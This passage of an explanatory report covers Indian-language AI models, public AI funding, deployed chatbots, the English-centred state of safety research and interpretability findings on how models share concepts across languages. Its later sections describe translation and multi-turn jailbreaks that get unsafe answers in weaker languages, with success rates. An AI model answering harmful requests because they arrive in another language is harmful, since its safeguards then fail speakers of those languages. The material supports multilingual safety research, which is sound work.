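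Param2's context window is only 4,096 tokens, or about 2,000 words at two tokens per word. The question, any reference documents and the answer must all fit within it. BharatGen has promised a version with a much longer window.

In the BharatGen consortium's own tests, Param2 scored higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a translated exam in Hindi (59.2% to 50.3%) and on general-knowledge questions averaged over ten Indian languages (73.0% to 71.7%). It scored lower on Sanskriti, a test of knowledge about Indian culture (66.5% to 75.1%). BharatGen switched off every model's reasoning mode for the comparison, which may have lowered the scores of models that depend on it.

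Under the heading "No Guardrails", BharatGen warns that Param2 has not gone through training on human ratings or any other alignment procedure, and that it may produce harmful text. It calls the model "Not Production-Ready" and tells organisations to add their own filters and run their own safety tests before using it. This is more candid than most model releases, but a state government department that wants to use Param2 would have to do safety work that BharatGen hasn't done in any of the 22 languages.

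The licence is also more restrictive than Sarvam's. The government repository page, BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026), lists it as CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids commercial use. Both developers call their models open, but a start-up that could build a paid product on Sarvam's weights would need separate permission to do so with BharatGen's.

### Public money, open data and other Indian models

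Both developers have had help from the IndiaAI Mission, a central government programme with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about ₹104 billion. According to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, 44% of the money goes to computing power, 19% to foundation models and just under 2% to the datasets platform. The budget the cabinet approved in 2024 also set aside ₹20.46 crore for "safe and trusted AI", about 0.2% of the total.

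By June 2026 the mission's shared pool had more than 45,000 GPUs, chips for training and running models. According to Kanchwala, Kumar told critics that about 20 start-ups got access at a 40% discount and that the government paid the subsidy to cloud companies, not to Sarvam. Sarvam still benefited most, with subsidies for 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Sarvam AI Launches 30B & 105B Models, Claims Edge Over Global Rivals*.

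The mission also supports smaller projects. Socket AI's EKA-1 has 26 billion parameters, and its developer says it supports more than 100 Indian and international languages, though that number is little evidence of quality in any one of them. ZenteiQ's Dhīr models, with 2 and 5 billion parameters, are small enough for offline use. Gnani.ai, which makes voice software, also unveiled models around the February summit (Madgula, 2026, *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models*).

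Many services need translation and speech software more than they need a new language model. BHASHINI, a government platform that opened in 2022, supplies speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis that developers can add to their products. AI4Bharat, the Madras research group behind IndicConformer, publishes many of the models and datasets that such systems use. Its IndicTrans2 translates between English and all 22 scheduled languages, and anyone can download it. Developers can use these tools to give an English-first model a Hindi or Odia interface.

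### Foreign companies' assistants

People in India can also use the large foreign assistants directly. Google launched its Gemini app there in 2024 with support for nine Indian languages, and Meta added Hindi, including romanised Hindi, to its WhatsApp assistant the same year. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a cheaper ChatGPT plan for India at ₹399 a month and later offered it free for a year. Anthropic has an office in Bengaluru.

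Companies such as OpenAI can reach farmers who already use WhatsApp without a ministry's support. Most of their models' weights are private, so outsiders can test the answers but can't examine how the models produced them. OpenAI's IndQA benchmark tests cultural knowledge but doesn't test whether ChatGPT refuses dangerous requests in languages such as Telugu.

### What "sovereign" can mean

Indian officials and companies often call domestic models "sovereign". The word usually means that India can use and control a model without another country's permission. BharatGen's chief executive, Rishi Bal, defines sovereignty in Free Press Journal's *No Single Tariff Can Hit Us* as a guarantee of access, of control, and of knowing what has gone into the model. A model can meet one part of that definition and miss another:

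| Model | How developers made it | Foreign chips, software or base model | Running it in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | From scratch, in India | Nvidia chips and technical support | Open weights, commercial use allowed |
| Param2 | From scratch, with Indian data centres | Nvidia chips and training software | Open weights, non-commercial use only |
| Dhīr 2B and 5B | From scratch, on Google's cloud | Google chips | Suitable for offline use |
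| Sarvam-M | By further training of a French model | Mistral Small as the base | Sarvam no longer offers it on its service |
| DeepSeek's models | In China | The whole model | Sarvam hosts them on its own GPUs |

Models trained in India can still depend on foreign technology. CiOL's *Sarvam launches open weight AI models built for multilingual India* credits Nvidia with technical support for Sarvam's training. BharatGen's energy figures for Param2 imply about 512 Nvidia H100s running for 24 days. In August, the minister Jitin Prasad told parliament that India's computing supply "draws on globally sourced GPUs", according to Financial Express.

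Bal says BharatGen works with several chip suppliers and data-centre companies, all in India, so that no single tariff can stop it. This is a reasonable way to reduce the risk, but Param2's documentation lists only Nvidia chips. A second supplier would probably also be foreign, at least until Indian factories can make comparable chips.

Companies can host models in India that were developed elsewhere. In November, Sarvam opened Token Factory, which runs other companies' models on GPUs in India, including models from Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Critics complained that this was a strange business for a company whose purpose was to build Indian models. Kumar replied that many Indian firms need their data to stay in the country. His reply is reasonable, because a bank with that requirement can meet it by running a Chinese model on an Indian server.

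The kind of sovereignty worth paying for depends on the risk. Local hosting keeps data in the country. Downloaded weights, Indian or foreign, protect against a supplier cutting off access, because they keep working on hardware the user already has. Being unable to build the next model is harder to guard against, and every Indian developer in the table still faces that risk.

The last part of Bal's definition, knowing what is in the model, matters most for safety, and current releases only partly meet it. BharatGen publishes how many tokens came from each broad category and acknowledges that some of the text came from the internet. That helps, but a safety researcher would also want to know which harmful requests in Marathi, if any, the training data included.

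### Building a model or adapting one

In his interview with Chatterjee, Bal makes two arguments for building models from scratch. The first is that a country that buys its aircraft engines never learns to make them, so he would judge India's progress over five years rather than six months. The second is that companies with open models today may close their future ones. Foreign companies can't take back weights they have already released, but if they stopped releasing new ones, models adapted from the old weights would slowly fall behind.

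Training a model from scratch also has a technical advantage, because the developer can choose a tokenizer that suits Indian scripts. Developers who adapt a foreign model usually inherit its tokenizer. Sarvam kept Mistral's tokenizer for Sarvam-M but designed its own for its later models.

The later models' higher index scores are weaker evidence for training a model from scratch, because the 105B model is more than four times the size of Sarvam-M and both newer models also benefited from better data and training methods. A fair test would compare them with an adapted model of the same size and date.

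The main reasons to adapt an existing model are cost and scale. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an extra stage of training on Indian languages that Nvidia gave its Nemotron 3.5 Super model. Because natural text was scarce, Nvidia's researchers used a Google model to translate English documents into 22 Indian languages. They produced about 2.5 trillion tokens in 12 priority languages, including 225 billion in Latin letters, and 327 billion tokens in the other ten. The total is four fifths of the amount of Indian-language text that BharatGen used for Param2, and Nvidia's team suggests that other developers could use the translated text.

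Translated text can teach a model Odia grammar, but it covers only what English speakers wrote about, and it repeats the translator's mistakes. The ten languages with the least natural text also got only about 12% of the new tokens, none of them in Latin letters. Nvidia combined the translations with natural text, which should help in languages that have some.

Developers who adapt a released chat model start with the original company's safety training, an advantage that the debate about sovereignty tends to miss. Nobody knows how well that training works in Hindi or how much of it survives further training, but developers who start from scratch have to do all of it themselves. Sarvam did so for its own models, while BharatGen released Param2 without safety training.

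The two approaches also overlap. Sarvam used a Google model and an Anthropic model to test its home-grown model, and an Indian developer could train a model from scratch on Nvidia's translations. Unless a service specifically needs domestic control, the sensible choice is whichever model performs best and most safely in its users' language.

### Launch announcements and evidence of use

Partnership announcements are much easier to find than usage figures. Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) describes Sarvam's work with UIDAI, the agency that runs India's Aadhaar identity system. Voice&Data's *BharatGen launches 17B AI model in 22 Indian languages* lists MahaGPT, a project with the government of Maharashtra, among the demonstrations planned for the February summit. These projects show that governments are interested, but not how many people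 got a correct answer.

Download counts are not a much better measure of use. The government's repository shows 94 downloads of Param2, while BharatGen's page on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, shows 37,600. One person can download a model many times, automated systems download models constantly, and a single download could serve a million users or none.

Sarvam's figure for its voice products is a closer measure of real use. According to Mint, Kumar says they handle 750 million minutes a year, or about two million a day. If that is right, even rare failures affect many people. But the total isn't broken down by language, and a long call may mean that the system was helping the caller or that it kept misunderstanding them. The IndiaAI Mission counts 62 prototypes and 20 systems in use across public institutions.

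### Services that researchers have studied in use

A few smaller services offer better evidence because their developers have published studies of them. Most of these services combine an Indian-language interface with a language model developed abroad, and restrict the model to a collection of approved documents. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches the collection for passages relevant to the question, and the model uses them to write an answer.

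ASHABot is a chatbot for ASHAs, the women who provide basic health services in India's villages. Microsoft Research India and the non-profit Khushi Baby built it on one of OpenAI's models and tested it over WhatsApp in Rajasthan. When the bot can't find an answer in its documents, it passes the question to the ASHAs' supervisors.

The researchers interviewed health workers and supervisors and read the message logs. The health workers asked the bot basic or sensitive questions they were reluctant to ask a supervisor, which may be its greatest benefit. They also treated its answers as authoritative, which makes errors more dangerous because a health worker who trusts a wrong answer will repeat it to a family. Supervisors learned from the questions sent to them but worried about the extra work and about being held responsible. The study was not designed to measure whether patients became healthier.

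CataractBot, also from Microsoft Research India, answers questions from people having cataract surgery at an eye hospital in Bengaluru. It replies immediately using hospital-approved documents, and medical staff then check the answer and correct it if necessary. In a study with 49 participants, people valued being able to ask at any hour and trusted the bot because they knew an expert would check its answers. This review is a strong safeguard in any language the staff can read, but it depends on their time, so it would be far harder to provide for millions of users of a national service than for a few dozen hospital patients.

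Farmer.Chat, a service from the non-profit Digital Green, accepts questions as text or speech and draws its answers from agricultural documents and training videos. Its developers reported in 2024 that it had answered over 300,000 questions from more than 15,000 farmers in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. That is an average of about 20 questions per farmer, which shows repeated use. The figures don't measure whether the advice improved harvests, which would require a comparison with similar farmers who didn't have the service.

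Jugalbandi, an assistant for finding government benefits, is better known than any of these, but much of the public information about it dates from its launch. In 2023 it covered ten languages and 171 of roughly 20,000 government programmes. It used AI4Bharat's software to turn a villager's spoken question into English text, looked up the programme in English, and translated the answer back. A mistranslated income limit could send someone to the wrong office or deter an eligible family from applying, and a reviewer who checked only the English answer would miss the error.

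## Why safety and interpretability tools were built for English

A developer who wanted to know whether a service like Jugalbandi gives harmful answers in Hindi would first look for a test, filter or method that researchers had already checked. Most published work of this kind is on English, and counts by several research teams agree fairly well on the share. The reasons for this focus on English are harder to establish because the evidence is mostly indirect.

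### How much of the research is in English

The main count of safety papers comes from Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They searched for "safe" or "safety" in abstracts from the 2020 to 2024 conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology, and found nearly 300 papers. They chose these venues because they expected a wider range of languages there than at the big machine-learning conferences.

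The researchers labelled each paper by hand. They discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models and sorted the rest by topic and language. If a paper didn't name its language, they looked up the datasets it used. To check consistency, four pairs of annotators each labelled a separate batch of 20 papers twice. Their agreement averaged at least 0.80 on every question, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

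| Year | English-only papers | All other papers | Gap | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 77% |

Yong and colleagues stress that the gap between English-only papers and the rest grew from 5 papers to 83, but the English-only share did not rise. Both groups grew about four and a half times between 2023 and 2024, so the mix of languages stayed roughly the same.

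English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Most other languages, including Telugu, appeared mainly in papers that covered many languages at once. The only paper that included Afrikaans covered about 30 languages. Such a paper can report a score for Telugu but has little room to explain it.

Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never named the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did. Readers could easily mistake a result about English for one about language models in general.

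Companies' own reports show a similar gap. Yong and colleagues looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Of the 24 whose developers had published a system report, 20 supported many languages. Only 5 reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Some of the other developers may have done this work without reporting it.

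The survey's two main limits may bias it in opposite directions. It covers one family of venues, chosen for its variety of languages, so the English share may be higher elsewhere. The keyword filter could also miss hate speech papers that never use the word "safety", and researchers have done a good deal of work on hate speech in languages other than English.

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) collected 144 public safety datasets through suggestions from other researchers and by following references. English was the only language in 113 of them (78%), the same share as in Yong's papers over the five years. Ten datasets were only in Chinese and one was only in Hindi.

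Later counts show more work on other languages, but they can't show whether the balance between English and other languages has changed. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) narrowed about 1,500 search results to 50 relevant studies, many from 2025 and 2026. It excluded English-only work, so it can't measure English's share of the research. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 27 safety benchmarks. Nearly all were multilingual or non-English, but only seven focused mainly on low-resource languages.

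### Where the labelled data comes from

Much multilingual safety data began as English text. PolyGuard, the largest multilingual safety training set in Mustafa and Wu's review, has 1.91 million examples, 77% of which are machine translations of human-labelled English text. DuoGuard's developers claim support for 29 languages, but 81.4% of their starting data is English and the rest is French, Spanish and German. Native speakers wrote all the material in only eight of the review's 37 benchmarks, ten of which test general ability.

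Safety data is unusually hard to translate, even though translation is cheap. When SafetyBench, a benchmark, used ChatGPT to translate unsafe content, ChatGPT refused some of it and altered some of the unsafe answers, so SafetyBench switched to Baidu's translation service. In another project, adding a language model and human editors to the process cut the error rate for Bengali translations from 71% to 12%.

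The same procedure can also produce much worse data in one language than in another. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audits 20 datasets separately for Hausa, Swahili and French. One project had translated policy documents into Hausa and Swahili with the same software and checks. The Swahili text scored 93.30 for translation quality, but the Hausa text scored 66.37, which was below the project's threshold for acceptance.

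Interpretability researchers also depend on English text. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, each meant to stand for one concept. Researchers must train an SAE on sample text. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) notes that this text is mostly English for ready-made SAEs and treats that as a source of bias to avoid.

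### Who decides what counts as harm

Projects need a list of harms before they can label messages as harmful, and most use lists from American and European companies, regulators and industry groups. PolyGuard, for example, applies one industry list to 17 languages without checking whether it fits the cultures of their speakers.

People also tend to write tests about the harms they know. About half of the datasets in *SafetyPrompts* are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. Röttger and colleagues list the five universities or non-profits and the five companies that contributed to the most datasets. Nine of the ten are American, and the other is China's Alibaba. Many people at the nine American organisations grew up speaking languages other than English, so this is only rough evidence about who wrote the tests.

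Adapting an English dataset doesn't necessarily change its list of harms. CultureGuard, a multilingual safety dataset, replaced references to US Social Security numbers with Aadhaar numbers but kept the original categories. IndoSafety, a test for Indonesian languages, added seven new categories, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs.

Imported categories explain some gaps, but the source of the data can also create them. Onuoha and colleagues found no natively written data on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili, though both harms exist everywhere. Nearly all the native data came from Twitter, where researchers had mostly been studying hate speech and sentiment. People seldom ask for suicide methods there, so a dataset of tweets would contain few examples even if its categories included self-harm.

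### What researchers and judge models can read

A researcher who can't read Hindi can still ask a model to explain its Hindi decisions in English. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested how far such explanations can be trusted. They asked two families of models to classify text in five languages and point out the words behind each decision, then compared explanations in English with those in the language of the text.

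The English explanations could agree better with the words that human annotators had picked out, but they were less closely tied to what drove the model's decision. Measured by how much the prediction changes when researchers delete the cited words, English explanations were up to 5.7 times worse, although the models classified the texts about equally well. Someone who reads only English may therefore get a more convincing but less accurate explanation.

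Researchers also depend on judge models to grade answers, and these were trained mostly on English. In TukaBench, a safety test that includes Hausa, the judge's grades matched those of human graders on 69.4% of answers. Without an English figure from the same test, it is unclear how much of the disagreement was due to the language. Whatever the cause, a team with a judge this unreliable has to pay people to grade answers or publish results it can't fully trust, a choice English-language teams face less often.

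### Reuse of earlier datasets

Researchers often build new safety datasets from older ones. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their material from existing datasets, up from 10 of 43 the year before. Reuse saves work and makes results easier to compare. But because most of the older material is in English, a choice made for English in 2022 can shape a Hindi test years later.

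Reusing datasets can make a language look better served than it is, even when the original text isn't English. One Swahili dataset has 101,014 labelled items, but its creators made it by merging and relabelling three collections that Onuoha and colleagues had already counted. Another collection, built to study sentiment, is also used in safety work, although its creators had deleted offensive posts.

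### What reviewers reward

Researchers need publications, and reviewers treat work on languages other than English differently. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) examined 15,645 reviews of language technology papers for comments that judged a paper by its choice of language rather than by how well it met its own aims. An example would be asking for experiments in Japanese in a paper on Korean grammar. Asking for more languages would be fair if the paper claimed its method worked for all languages.

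The researchers labelled 529 review passages by hand and used them to choose a language model to classify the rest. They found biased comments in 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, compared with 0.4% for English papers. This ratio of about 40 to 1 includes unearned praise, such as applause for any work on a neglected language. For negative comments alone, the rates were about 10.5% and 0.35%, or 30 to 1.

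Dataset papers attracted negative comments about three times as often as papers on new models (2.19% compared with 0.66%). This is discouraging for anyone planning a safety test in Odia, since a new test would be published as a dataset paper. Yong and colleagues also found that safety papers on a single non-English language were more likely than English ones to appear in workshops, which are usually less prestigious than the main conferences.

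These findings do not prove that bias keeps papers out. Barkhordar and colleagues did not measure the effect on acceptance, and because most of the public reviews are of accepted papers, the study could have missed the worst cases. Part of the difference may also come from the definition of bias, because a reviewer who takes English for granted has little reason to comment on it. But a young researcher choosing a topic would be right to expect reviewers to question the choice of English less often.

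### The cost of native annotators

Good annotation in many languages is expensive and hard to organise. Professionals were paid $19 to $54 an hour to adapt prompts for RTP-LX, a test of toxic language in 28 languages. Building AfriHate, which covers hate speech in 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions. Interpretability researchers also have tight budgets. *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) presents a tool for reading a model's intermediate predictions in Indian languages, but limited resources and missing pretraining data restricted the work to one small model, Sarvam-1.

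Cost alone can't explain why safety tools were built for English. The Indian company Krutrim paid for native expertise to build BharatBench, a test of general ability, using in-house linguists for 22 Indian languages. According to Mustafa and Wu, no safety benchmark for Indian languages has attempted anything on that scale.

Careful annotation can also make up for some of the shortage of data. In a competition to detect hate speech, the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo and 0.81 in English. The Bodo annotators agreed with each other much more often than the English ones, and the Bodo examples were easier on average. The result shows that a small language can have a reliable dataset, but not that hate speech detection generally works better in Bodo.

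### The argument for working in English first

These causes explain how the field came to focus on English. Whether it should continue to do so is a separate question, and there is a serious argument that it should:

1. Most safety data and most research staff work in English, so the same time and money achieve more there.
2. Models share concepts across languages.
3. Findings and safeguards developed in English therefore carry over to other languages.
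4. So effort in English protects everyone who uses a model.

This argument is attractive given India's budget. The IndiaAI Mission's original ₹20.46 crore for "safe and trusted AI" comes to about ₹93 lakh, or ₹9.3 million, for each of the 22 scheduled languages. Twenty-two separate programmes funded at that level would probably all be weak. Developers also replace models every few months, and an English test is ready to run on the day a new model comes out.

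Research done in English has also helped speakers of other languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe research in which translating messages into English before classifying them worked better than using multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. In another study, researchers took the layers that matter most for safety from a model aligned in a high-resource language and moved them into a model for a low-resource language. This made the second model safer without new training.

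Researchers could test the claim that English work achieves more by giving two teams equal funds, one for English work and one for native data in other languages, and comparing how much each reduces harm. The claim is plausible today, partly because past work on English datasets makes new English projects cheaper. But work in other languages may cost less than people assume. In one Hindi project, 40,000 carefully filtered translated examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Supporters of English-first work could fairly reply that those examples were translated from English.

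Whether models share concepts across languages is also an empirical question. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* presents evidence that multilingual models operate primarily in English, which would support the argument that tools built for English also work in other languages. If researchers changed an internal direction that controls refusals in English and it had no effect in a Hindi conversation, that would be evidence against sharing. Even if the change did work in Hindi, it might not work in Santali, because models have seen far less Santali text.

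Even if a model shares concepts across languages, its safeguards may not carry over. It could have a good concept of poisoning people and still misread *marne* in the farmer's question about rats. Transfer also depends on the safeguard. Yong and colleagues cite studies in which training against toxic and biased text transferred well but refusal training did not. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that even training that transfers well can make a model's writing worse in other languages. To refute the claim that safeguards carry over in a particular model, researchers would need to train it to refuse in English only and find that it answers the same harmful requests much more often in Hindi than in English.

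That experiment requires harmful requests in Hindi and someone who can judge the answers. This is the most serious difficulty for an English-only policy, because nobody can confirm its central assumption, that transfer works, without doing some of the work the policy postpones. Developers who rely on transfer should therefore be among the most eager to fund tests in other languages, but few of the developers in Yong's survey reported doing any.

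The claim that English work protects everyone is partly factual and partly a value judgement. The factual part is wrong for any harm that English datasets leave out, such as the categories specific to Indonesia. It is also wrong if a model is weaker in some languages, because an attacker who speaks only English can exploit the weakness with translation software. Developers do fix such problems. Onuoha and colleagues report that a simple translation attack produced unsafe answers in Swahili about 83% of the time in 2023 but had largely stopped working by 2026. Attacks spread over several messages still succeeded in roughly 42% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and language.

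A policy can produce the largest average improvement and still leave Bodo speakers with the least protection. Someone who cares mainly about the total number of people protected might accept that for a time, but someone who thinks every supported language needs a minimum standard would not. Experiments can't settle this disagreement because it depends on a value judgement about who should bear the remaining risk.

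The argument for starting with English is strongest for harms that are much the same everywhere. Instructions for making a bomb are dangerous in any language, so it makes sense to start with the large English datasets and then adapt them. But the argument does not justify releasing a model in Odia without testing it in Odia. MultiJail, a widely used test of whether models answer dangerous requests, has only 315 prompts per language, and paying Odia speakers to write and grade that many would cost very little compared with training a model.

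## How a model represents several languages internally

The case for starting safety research in English assumes that a model uses one set of concepts for all languages and translates only at input and output. If so, someone who uses English text to locate the concept of poisoning inside a model has also located it for Hindi. Researchers have tested this assumption by examining models' internal activity, and they mostly find that languages do share concepts. It is less clear how closely those concepts are tied to English.

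### Layers and the residual stream

A language model converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Llama-2 70B, the largest model in a family Meta released in 2023, uses 8,192 numbers per token. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in this model. Each layer computes a change from the token's own vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, and adds that change:

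*vector after layer j = vector after layer j − 1 + change from layer j*

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Layer 60 can use whatever layer 10 added, unless a layer in between has canceled it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector *h* by a table *U* that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token, written softmax(*Uh*).

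### Reading a word from a middle layer

The vector has the same length after every layer, so a researcher can do the last step early. Multiplying the vector after layer 50 by the same table shows which word the model would favour if it skipped the remaining 30 layers. This method is called the logit lens because the scores are called logits.

The logit lens has an advantage here because it needs no training. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction that makes the middle layers match the final output. If the middle layers favored an English word before the model produced a Hindi one, that correction would tend to hide the English word.

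The claim that models "work in English" owes much to a logit lens experiment. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, *fleur* ("flower"), for the model to translate. The researchers chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English equivalents so they could read both probabilities directly at every layer.

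In the 70B model, the result had three phases:

- **Layers 1 to 40:** the probabilities were spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary.
- **Layers 41 to 70:** the English word was more probable than the Chinese one.
- **Layers 71 to 80:** the Chinese word took over.

Wendler and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the middle layers hold concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because the model saw so much English in training. In their view, it is too simple to say that the model translated *fleur* into English and then into Chinese. They measured how much of each vector affects the word scores. Until about layer 70, the figure was only around 20% of what it is for an ordinary token's vector, so the logit lens misses most of what the middle layers contain.

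The experiment shows which words the middle layers resemble. It doesn't show that the model composes English sentences internally, or that the resemblance to English affects the answer. The tasks were also very simple, with one-word answers.

Part of the effect may come from the tokenizer. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of the English one. All the Chinese words were single tokens. In Russian, where only 13% of the words were, the English word's probability still rose first. The detour through English may therefore be longer in languages whose words split into many tokens. Odia would make a good test because Llama-3.1's tokenizer breaks it into very small pieces.

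### Three hypotheses and what they predict

People who say that a model "thinks in English" can mean quite different things. The hypotheses are easier to tell apart by what each one predicts:

| Hypothesis | What the logit lens should find in the middle layers | Distinctions that English lacks |
|---|---|---|
| English pivot: the model translates into English words and works on those | English words | Lost |
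| Neutral concepts: all languages share concepts that favour none of them | No favoured language | Kept |
| Leaning concepts: languages share concepts that lie closest to the main training language | Mostly words of that language | Kept |

Family terms illustrate the last column. Hindi has separate words for a father's younger brother (*chacha*) and a mother's brother (*mama*), but both are "uncle" in English. A model that replaced each Hindi word with an English one would often confuse the two when translating into Marathi, which also has separate words for them.

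Under all three hypotheses, the model shares some concepts across languages. If it kept separate concepts for each language, its internal representations of a sentence and its translation would be no more similar than those of two unrelated sentences.

### Evidence that languages share concepts

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested whether models represent translations similarly, using 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They measured how similar in direction the vectors for each pair were, then subtracted the similarity between unrelated sentences. Translations had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. This was true of two versions of Llama, Baichuan-2 (trained mainly on Chinese) and BLOOM (trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages).

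Under the logit lens, Llama-3's middle layers favoured English words even when the model was processing Chinese text, while Baichuan-2's favoured Chinese words even when it was processing English. BLOOM's middle layers favoured no language clearly and mostly decoded into meaningless symbols. Language models therefore don't inherently favour English. The preference seems to depend on the training data, as the leaning-concepts hypothesis predicts, and a model trained on balanced data may have neutral concepts.

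Similarity alone doesn't prove that a model uses the shared concepts. To test that, Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3's internal vectors for the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's internal vectors as it continued Spanish or Chinese text. This shifted the mood of the text about as well as a difference computed from the Spanish or Chinese words for "good" and "bad", with little loss of fluency.

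Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for grammar in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They used sparse autoencoders to find features for grammatical concepts that are active in many languages. When they removed only these features, the accuracy of classifiers that used the model's activity to recognise grammar fell to near chance in every language.

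In 2025 Anthropic traced how its Claude 3.5 Haiku model found the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness activated a feature for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the question and led the model to produce the word for "large" in that language.

Anthropic's researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with "synonym" features found using an English prompt. The model answered with a synonym in the language of each question, although the researchers had to amplify the new features to six times their normal strength. They also changed the output language while leaving the rest of the task intact. However, the shared features for largeness often had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in the other languages. Of the three explanations, shared concepts that lean toward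 English fit these results best.

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its features across languages than a smaller model did. If sharing continues to increase with model size, results from small models may understate how much today's large models share features across languages.

### Activation patching and the order of events

Activation patching changes a model's vectors, while the logit lens only reads them. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a vector from one run into the other, and lets the second run continue. Any change in the output must come from what the copied vector contained.

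For example, the researcher might have the model translate the French word for "sun" into Hindi in one run, and the German word for "elephant" into Italian in another. If the researcher copies the "elephant" vectors into the first run, starting at an early enough layer, the model answers with the Hindi word for "elephant". This changes the concept without changing the output language, so the model must store the two at least partly separately.

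In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used patching to find out when the language and the content of an answer become available. They took sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to Chinese. One layer at a time, they copied the vector for the last token of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one.

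An improvement after such a copy could mean that the vector carried the sentence's content, or only a general signal such as "write in English". To tell which, Qian and Scherrer also copied vectors from the wrong sentence and the average vector over many sentences. If the wrong sentence's vector works equally well, the improvement does not depend on the sentence's content.

In Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, copying had almost no effect before layer 15. The rest happened in three steps:

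- **Layers 15 and 16, a switch to English.** Where the successful run was a translation into English, between 68% and 94% of outputs changed to English. Vectors from the wrong sentence worked just as well as those from the right one.
- **Layer 17, content.** The right sentence's vector began to improve translations, while the wrong one made them worse. In a separate reading test with four options per question, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17 with the right vector. With the wrong one it stayed at 26%, roughly what guessing would give.
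- **Around layer 24, the specific target language.** Copying could now change the output between languages other than English, but much less reliably. It worked in 42% of cases for Khmer and Hindi, which use different scripts, and in 8% for Ukrainian and Russian.

Two other models went through the same steps in the same order:

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
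|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The steps were less distinct in Llama, where the switch to English built up over several layers.

The English signal works equally well when it comes from the wrong sentence, so it can't be a translation of the sentence. It behaves more like a default output language, which later layers override when the user wants a different one. Some of the English in the earlier logit lens findings may reflect this default rather than English content.

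The result doesn't rule out an English pivot altogether, because it doesn't show what form the content takes once it arrives. Qian and Scherrer also changed only one token's vector at a time. Their method shows when information becomes available at that token, but the model may have computed it earlier at another.

The switch to English was also hard to attribute to individual features. When Qian and Scherrer added and removed a few hand-checked sparse autoencoder features, at most 5% of outputs changed to English.

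### Language-specific components

Languages share representations in the middle layers, but a good deal of the processing in other layers is language-specific. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, and some neurons are active mainly for one language. Tang and colleagues found such neurons in BLOOM and Llama-2 in 2024 and could change the output language by switching them on or off, according to a summary in *Multilingual Steering by Design* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026). Most of these neurons are in the first and last layers. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and also found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing emerging in the later layers.

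Al Ghussin and colleagues calculated a "language vector" for each of 21 languages by averaging a model's activity on that language and subtracting the average for all the others. In the layers they chose for changing the output language, vectors for related languages, such as the Romance ones, were more similar than those for languages from different families.

They chose those layers by measuring how much of the variation among the language vectors lies along one common direction. A share near 100% would mean that the languages are almost indistinguishable, and a low share would mean that they have little in common. The researchers could control the output language most reliably in layers that balance shared and language-specific activity. Changes in layers with mostly shared activity weren't specific enough, and changes in strongly language-specific layers tended to damage the text.

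A model could therefore represent the farmer's question about rat poison the same way in Hindi and English but answer it differently, because the layers that turn concepts into Hindi words had less training. A separate question is whether the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests also differ in the same way across languages.

### Results for Indian languages

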